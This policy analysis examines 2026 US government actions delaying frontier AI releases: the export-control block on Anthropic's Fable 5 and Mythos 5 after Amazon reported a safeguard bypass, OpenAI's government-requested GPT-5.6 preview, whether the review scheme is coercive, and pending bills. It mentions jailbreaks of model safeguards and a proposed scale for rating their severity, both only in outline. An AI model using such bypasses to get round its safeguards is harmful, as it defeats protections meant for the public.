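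Even if Anthropic was right about the bypass, its refusal to pause had downsides for others. On Friday afternoon officials had a warning from a respected company and little time to check it, and a pause of two or three days would have let both sides read the report. A regulator's power to extend a review is meant to provide that kind of time. But if the Anthropic source's account is accurate, the company had a 90-minute deadline and no explanation, so it could not judge whether a pause made sense.

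Officials also gave different reasons for the order, and each would have called for a different remedy. If the problem was a gap in the safeguards, Anthropic could close it. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Better checks on who was using them would address that. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to speed that up.

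Some critics suspected that the government's treatment of Anthropic was connected to an earlier dispute. Earlier in the year, the company had refused contract terms that would have allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, and the administration had then labelled it a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors. Sacks denied any connection. The government also slowed OpenAI's next release, although the reporting on these events mentions no similar dispute between OpenAI and the Pentagon. This suggests a wider worry about hacking, but it does not explain why Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received a request.

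Anthropic wanted Congress to create a government power to stop releases, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness in its safeguards, no developer could release anything. In 2024 and 2025 the institutes had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, which supports this argument. An official answered part of the argument by telling Axios that other models mattered less because none had reached the level of Mythos.

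### How the models came back

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model, and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The public still could not use Fable 5, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5.

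On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a complaint;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 18 full days offline.

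By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful than before. Anthropic could have trained the same filter while the model stayed on sale, as developers had done after many earlier findings.

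The company also published its own commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials expanded access to the model and its safeguards before broad release, assign engineers to work with the testers, and provide computing power for government research. It did not promise a minimum number of days or say it would wait for the results.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on four things: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first two. Officials and Anthropic had no agreed scale on June 12, when they argued about whether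 the problem was serious.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return. Its three models were Sol, the most capable; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand and was releasing the models first to a small group of partners at the officials' request.

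OpenAI sent the government a list of its proposed customers, and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The list was due to expand the following week. The earliest withheld message about approved partners is dated June 25, the day before the preview.

Sol's skill at hacking was probably the reason for the request. On one test of exploiting software flaws, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview while producing a third as much text. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of the "critical" level in its safety framework because the model had found flaws in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack.

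That reason fits the other two models less well. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which had been on general sale since April, yet most customers had to wait for Terra too.

OpenAI agreed to the preview but wrote in the same post that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. Sam Altman wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

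But OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for a phased release. It said that tests could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and it wanted to see whether the new safeguards blocked legitimate work. Human testers were due to spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the public launch. The extra time was therefore of some use to OpenAI, even if it would not have chosen to use it this way.

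During the preview, the US institute ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and that night OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* also quoted a White House official who denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". By July 10 all three models were available in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and to outside developers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*).

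GPT-5.6 launched publicly 13 days after its preview. The delay was the full 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on June 26, and shorter if it would have held a short preview anyway. OpenAI said on the day of the preview that it was holding back the wider release because the government had asked. By contrast, no one publicly said that government testing had delayed any of the nine releases between 2024 and the spring of 2026.

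### The two cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Days lost | 18 full days for Fable 5; two weeks or more for Mythos 5 | Up to 13 |
| Who decided | The commerce secretary | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Legal power used | Export controls | None |
| Reasons published | Reporters and lawyers described Lutnick's letter; Anthropic said it contained no specific details | OpenAI disclosed the request; a White House official denied giving clearance |
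| Part played by the US institute | Tested the old and new safeguards | Ran further tests during the preview |
| How it ended | Anthropic repaired the safeguards and made promises; Lutnick withdrew the controls but could restore them | OpenAI launched two days after the reported clearance |

The government acted on GPT-5.6 before its launch, when nobody outside OpenAI's small group of partners had built anything on it. Its action on Fable 5 affected customers much more, because that model had already been public for three days. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were already using it. Politicians in France and Britain took the withdrawal as a reason to depend less on American models.

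With a legal waiting period, any objection to Fable 5 would have come before the launch if testers had found the problem in time, but they might not have. Government and private testers had worked on the safeguards for weeks, and Amazon reported its bypass two days after the public release. More time would probably have helped the UK institute, which was partway to a broader jailbreak when its first testing window closed. Other companies would also have needed early access to the version with the public safeguards to find the bypass that Amazon found. Access to Mythos 5 would not have helped, because its hacking safeguards were already off.

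Ben Murphy, a fellow at the think tank IFP, warned that the order could make developers less open with the government about their models. Amazon, not Anthropic, had reported the bypass, so the order did not punish a company for its own disclosure. Still, a developer that saw a rival's best product taken off the market after one report might hesitate to send officials a similar report about its own. Anthropic's promise on June 30 to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks is evidence against Murphy's warning, although the company was trying to get its model back at the time.

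### Releases from August to November

The agencies finished their review framework at the start of August. That month OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the same names. OpenAI rated both "High" for hacking and for biology and chemistry, one level below "critical", and gave them the safeguards it had designed for the July versions. It is unclear whether a rule for "major new models" would cover releases like these.

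The next model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in phases on September 3, at first only to businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the same day, includes the UK institute's evaluations of whether the model behaves as intended and whether people can monitor its reasoning. The institute ran those tests at least three weeks before news broke that the White House wanted American testers to go first.

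A phased release is weak evidence that the US government reviewed a model. OpenAI phased the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its own tests. A developer whose model has just crossed its highest danger level for hacking has enough reason to start with a smaller group without being asked. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations in September.

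What officials did and said that month is better evidence. On September 17, ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, they were still writing to developers about approved partners, so their vetting of early users had not ended with that launch. The senior official who defended the request to keep models from the UK institute said the policy was to test every new frontier model in the US first. If that was accurate, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 both went through some form of US review. The official did not say how long the reviews took, and the messages to developers are still secret, so neither source shows whether a review changed a launch date.

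OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both became available that day in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the service for outside developers, and that people on ordinary paid plans could use them immediately. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The release had no stage for approved partners like the one in June.

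GPT-6.2 Astra was far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI had held back in June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported how the models did in 12 tests that the UK institute ran on its hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, GPT-6 Astra passed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12. The article appeared on December 1, two weeks after the launch.

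If ability alone determined how cautiously a model was released, the November launch should have been the slower of the two. There are several possible explanations for why it wasn't. OpenAI may have had much stronger safeguards by then, and the government may have improved its own defences, as the official had predicted in June. GPT-6 Astra had also been on the market since September, so its successor added less new danger. Or officials may have reviewed GPT-6.2 before anyone outside knew it existed. OpenAI had 75 days between the two launches, enough for a 30-day review if it handed over the model by October 18, and customers would have seen an ordinary launch on the planned day.

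## Whether the arrangement is still voluntary

Customers who got GPT-6.2 Astra on launch day could not tell whether OpenAI had needed the government's agreement to release it. The White House said no developer needed such agreement. Critics, including a former White House adviser, described a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice although no law creates it.

### What "voluntary" means

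A testing scheme is voluntary if a developer that refuses to take part is no worse off than it would be if the scheme did not exist. For example, if a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who fit a tracking device, a driver who declines still pays the ordinary premium, so the offer is voluntary. If the insurer instead raised premiums for drivers who declined, it would be penalising refusal, even if the form still described the device as optional.

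A developer that turns down the 30-day US review gives up the testers' findings, the officials' knowledge of real threats and their help in choosing early users. The review is still voluntary if the developer can launch on the day it planned, but not if officials respond to the refusal by blocking the model.

Government business can serve as either an incentive or a penalty. Officials who prefer to buy from companies that cooperate withhold a benefit from the others. But if officials give a company a label that drives away its other customers, they leave it worse off than if they had never asked for anything.

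A developer's choice to submit a model for testing is no longer free if the developer has good reason to expect a penalty for refusing, even if none has been imposed.

### The case for calling it coercion

The argument that the US arrangement fails this test has four steps.

1. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could take a frontier model off the market.
2. Two weeks later OpenAI, the next developer with a comparable model, held it back because officials asked.
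3. Other developers can expect the same request, and an order if they refuse.
4. Refusing therefore risks a loss much larger than the benefits of taking part.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes roughly this case. It calls the export controls on Anthropic "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Some people had reached the same conclusion earlier, based on the executive order alone. For example, the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called the scheme "de facto mandatory".

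Defenders of the arrangement usually answer the first step by citing the order's disclaimer. The disclaimer stops officials from citing that section of the order as authority for a licensing requirement, but it leaves their other powers alone. This is narrower than the reading by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which says the order explicitly forbids mandatory licensing. Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on export-control law, so he could stop Fable 5 ten days after the president signed the disclaimer without breaching its text.

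Anthropic's case also does not show what would happen to a developer that declined testing, because the company had let the government test the model and the dispute began only after the release. But any company that the same officials later contacted had reason to consider what happened to Anthropic when it did not comply with a request.

OpenAI said the second step was requested, not ordered, and gave its own safety reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. But in a message quoted by the Center for American Progress, Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". By that account, the request delayed the public launch by the full 13 days that followed the preview.

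Reluctance does not prove coercion, because companies often do things for governments that they would rather not do, to keep a contract or a good relationship. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That seems very likely, but no message from an official threatening OpenAI with the same treatment appears to have become public.

The third step has the least evidence. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the government's request to OpenAI as showing that it had not singled out Anthropic, which was a possible reading before OpenAI's preview. Officials also said in June that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and in September that every new frontier model would. Yet no developer has publicly refused a review, so nobody outside the government knows what would happen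 to one that did.

Officials have also been less obstructive than some critics expected. On the day of OpenAI's preview, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, predicted in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard that reassured it. Fable 5 returned five days later, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale eight days after that, a month before the agencies finished their framework.

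The last reply is that courts would stop a compulsory scheme. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written before the export controls, argues that judges would immediately block any permit process without a plausible statute behind it. There is also a constitutional objection. Mark and Scher classify limits on open release, or on selling access to a model over the internet, as a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow one.

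These are good arguments against a general permit scheme. In June, however, officials used an existing statute against two named models. The threat of such action can change what a developer does even if a court would eventually strike the action down. The developer would have to win in court soon enough to avoid the harm from the delay, and the FTC's case against Edwards took five months to reach even a temporary order. The developer would also be suing the government that was about to review its next model.

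A developer that receives a request has to weigh the cost of complying against the risk of refusing. Let D be the days of sales it loses by complying, L the days it would lose if the government blocked the model, and q the probability that a refusal leads to a block. If the developer cares only about days on sale, it should refuse when:

q × L < D

OpenAI lost 13 days by complying in June, and Anthropic lost 18 to the block. On those figures, refusing is the better choice unless q, the chance of a block, is above 13/18, or about 72%. But Anthropic could not know on June 12 that the controls would last only 18 days. A developer that expected a block to last 90 days should comply if it thought the chance of a block was above about 14%. A long block would be especially costly because, as Ball points out, developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors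 catch up.

For the few developers whose closed models match or exceed Mythos, the review is therefore probably no longer voluntary in the sense defined here. Even a modest chance of a long block makes refusal too risky, and officials have given those developers reason to think the chance is higher than that. This conclusion rests on two cases from one month, and a single developer that refused and launched without trouble would weaken it considerably. It does not apply to developers of open-weight models, which the framework does not cover.

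### What the critics and the administration disagree about

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that one president controls the standards, the choice of early users and the release dates, in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. It suggests that officials could clear the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but officials have withheld the names of the partners they cleared, so outsiders would have no way to notice.

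Ball was more worried that no standard existed. He called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials who applied them. The opening of his essay appears in *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the matter, though he also called the government's safety concerns serious and legitimate. A week earlier, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had similarly criticized a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions with few published standards. The agencies have since completed their framework but kept it secret.

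Unlike both, Just Security takes the companies' consent seriously and argues that the leading developers join because they gain from it. They help write the rules and become gatekeepers alongside the White House, while smaller rivals struggle to get in. The order does not say when the trusted partners' exclusive access ends, so a developer and the government could in theory restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, which fits this account. OpenAI's complaints about the June preview fit it less well, though the company may have wanted controls that it helped design and disliked ones that officials ran alone.

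The administration treats June as an emergency and cooperation as the norm. After the letter to Anthropic, a senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem". At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment covers internal controls on models, independent audits and review by a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "self-policing". Nobody announced a way to enforce it.

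On December 3 officials and company leaders set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Reviews by company boards and standards for controlling models are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord supports the administration's claim that it prefers agreement to regulation. But its published goals concern how companies run themselves, while the dispute over licensing is about when they may release a model.

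A scheme can also become hard to refuse without any threat from officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary today, baseline tomorrow", because voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become standards of care. If a model caused serious harm, the victims' lawyers would ask why its developer had skipped a review that its competitors accepted. On the day of the signing, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approved of a voluntary review but warned that it could become a "de facto gatekeeping regime" favouring established companies (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

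### Whether it amounts to an objection window

A coercive arrangement could still be fair and useful. Merger review is compulsory, and companies plan around it because they know how long it lasts and what happens at the end. The table compares the American and British arrangements of late 2026 with the seven parts of an objection window.

| Part of an objection window | United States | United Kingdom |
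|---|---|---|
| Trigger and duty to notify | Secret hacking threshold; developers may ask whether it applies; no duty | No trigger in law; access by agreement |
| Bar on acting while the clock runs | None during a review; an export order bars access but has no fixed end | None |
| Duty to supply information | By agreement, including the promises Anthropic made to regain its models | By agreement |
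| Power to object or extend, under a stated standard | Power used in June; no public standard | None |
| Clearance if the regulator stays silent | None | Developers need no clearance |
| Penalties for acting early | None for launching during a review; penalties for breaching an export order | None |
| Reasons and court review | Few reasons published; companies can challenge an export order in court | No decision to review |

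The United States can now stop a release, a power the 2024 agreements did not provide, but it has no binding timetable. The order's 30 days are a maximum, so testers still have no guaranteed time. Officials also don't have to finish by day 30, so developers have no date after which they can stop waiting.

The standard is mostly secret. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes, as a compromise, that officials keep their hacking tests classified but publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Merger law also combines a public threshold with a private investigation.

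A developer also has no protection from later action if the government raises no objection before launch. American antitrust agencies can act after their deadline for reviewing a merger too, but they have to persuade a judge. Lutnick needed only a letter to stop Fable 5 after its launch.

Developers have few ways to contest a decision. A judge can overturn an export order but not a request, and by the time anyone sues over an order, the model is already off the market.

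The American arrangement therefore resembles an approval system rather than an objection window. The authority chooses when to use its veto, without the usual application procedure, published criteria or appeal. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful, arguing that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" but lays the groundwork for a workable compulsory system, above all through a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A good test would be the hardest part to create from nothing, while Congress could add a deadline and an appeal in a few paragraphs.

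Britain's arrangement is clearly voluntary. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without UK testing and suffered no publicly known penalty, and no law gives the institute any of the seven parts. But while the White House's September request stood, American companies could refuse British testers but were not free to accept them.

### Proposals for a rule

By early December, three bills in the US Congress would have replaced the current arrangement with a law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A Senate draft in September had already included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That draft would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three later bills would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin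 and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a waiting period that applies to something other than release.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Wait, approval or neither |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent bodies; government may block dangerous models | Neither |
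| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests and safety standards before internal or external use; government may block release | Closer to approval; no fixed wait |
| Amodei's proposal | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Wait, but on internal use |

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Act would at least put the requirement in a statute, where developers could read it. The length of any delay would depend on whether the regulator had a deadline and what happened when it missed one. In its laws on new chemicals, Congress has at different times let companies proceed after a missed deadline and required them to keep waiting.

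The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in July, and describes requirements that vary with the size of the developer. Lori Trahan's revised version no longer has Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no waiting period, so a developer that heard nothing from the government could launch whenever it chose.

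Both bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety work. Ball had argued for something similar in June, with the government licensing private auditors. He thought the auditors could pay technical experts more than the government can, buy computing power faster and win other countries' trust more easily. He conceded that at first they would mostly check whether a company followed its own safety plan, but said companies were still best placed to write these plans.

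Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In practice, developers would have to wait for the tests, but Hashim and colleagues mention no fixed number of days. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties, due process and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That phrase is broad, but officials had no published standard when they acted in June.

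The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and most of the law's other provisions after 18 months. Until then, the law would mainly give officials a clearer legal basis for the kind of intervention they made in June. The UK institute has found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete is doubling every five months. If that continues, it will grow about twelvefold over those 18 months.

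The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto a bill and, according to Duball, still opposes federal AI legislation.

Ball raised a difficulty for any rule tied to a release date, which is that developers may soon update a model's weights weekly or daily and give different users different versions. A thirty-day wait would then either restart constantly or outlast the model it applied to. He preferred to regulate the developer as a whole, including how it uses models internally to speed up its research.

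In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed in November that developers who finish a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it internally to help build its successor. The proposal would not by itself delay the model's sale to the public.

This is the only one of the four proposals with a stated number of days. It would give testers time to look for the dangers of internal use, but would be harder to enforce than a wait before release, because outsiders cannot see which model an engineer is using. Amodei's plan therefore includes evaluators inside the companies, mandatory risk assessments, and a government power to block risky training.
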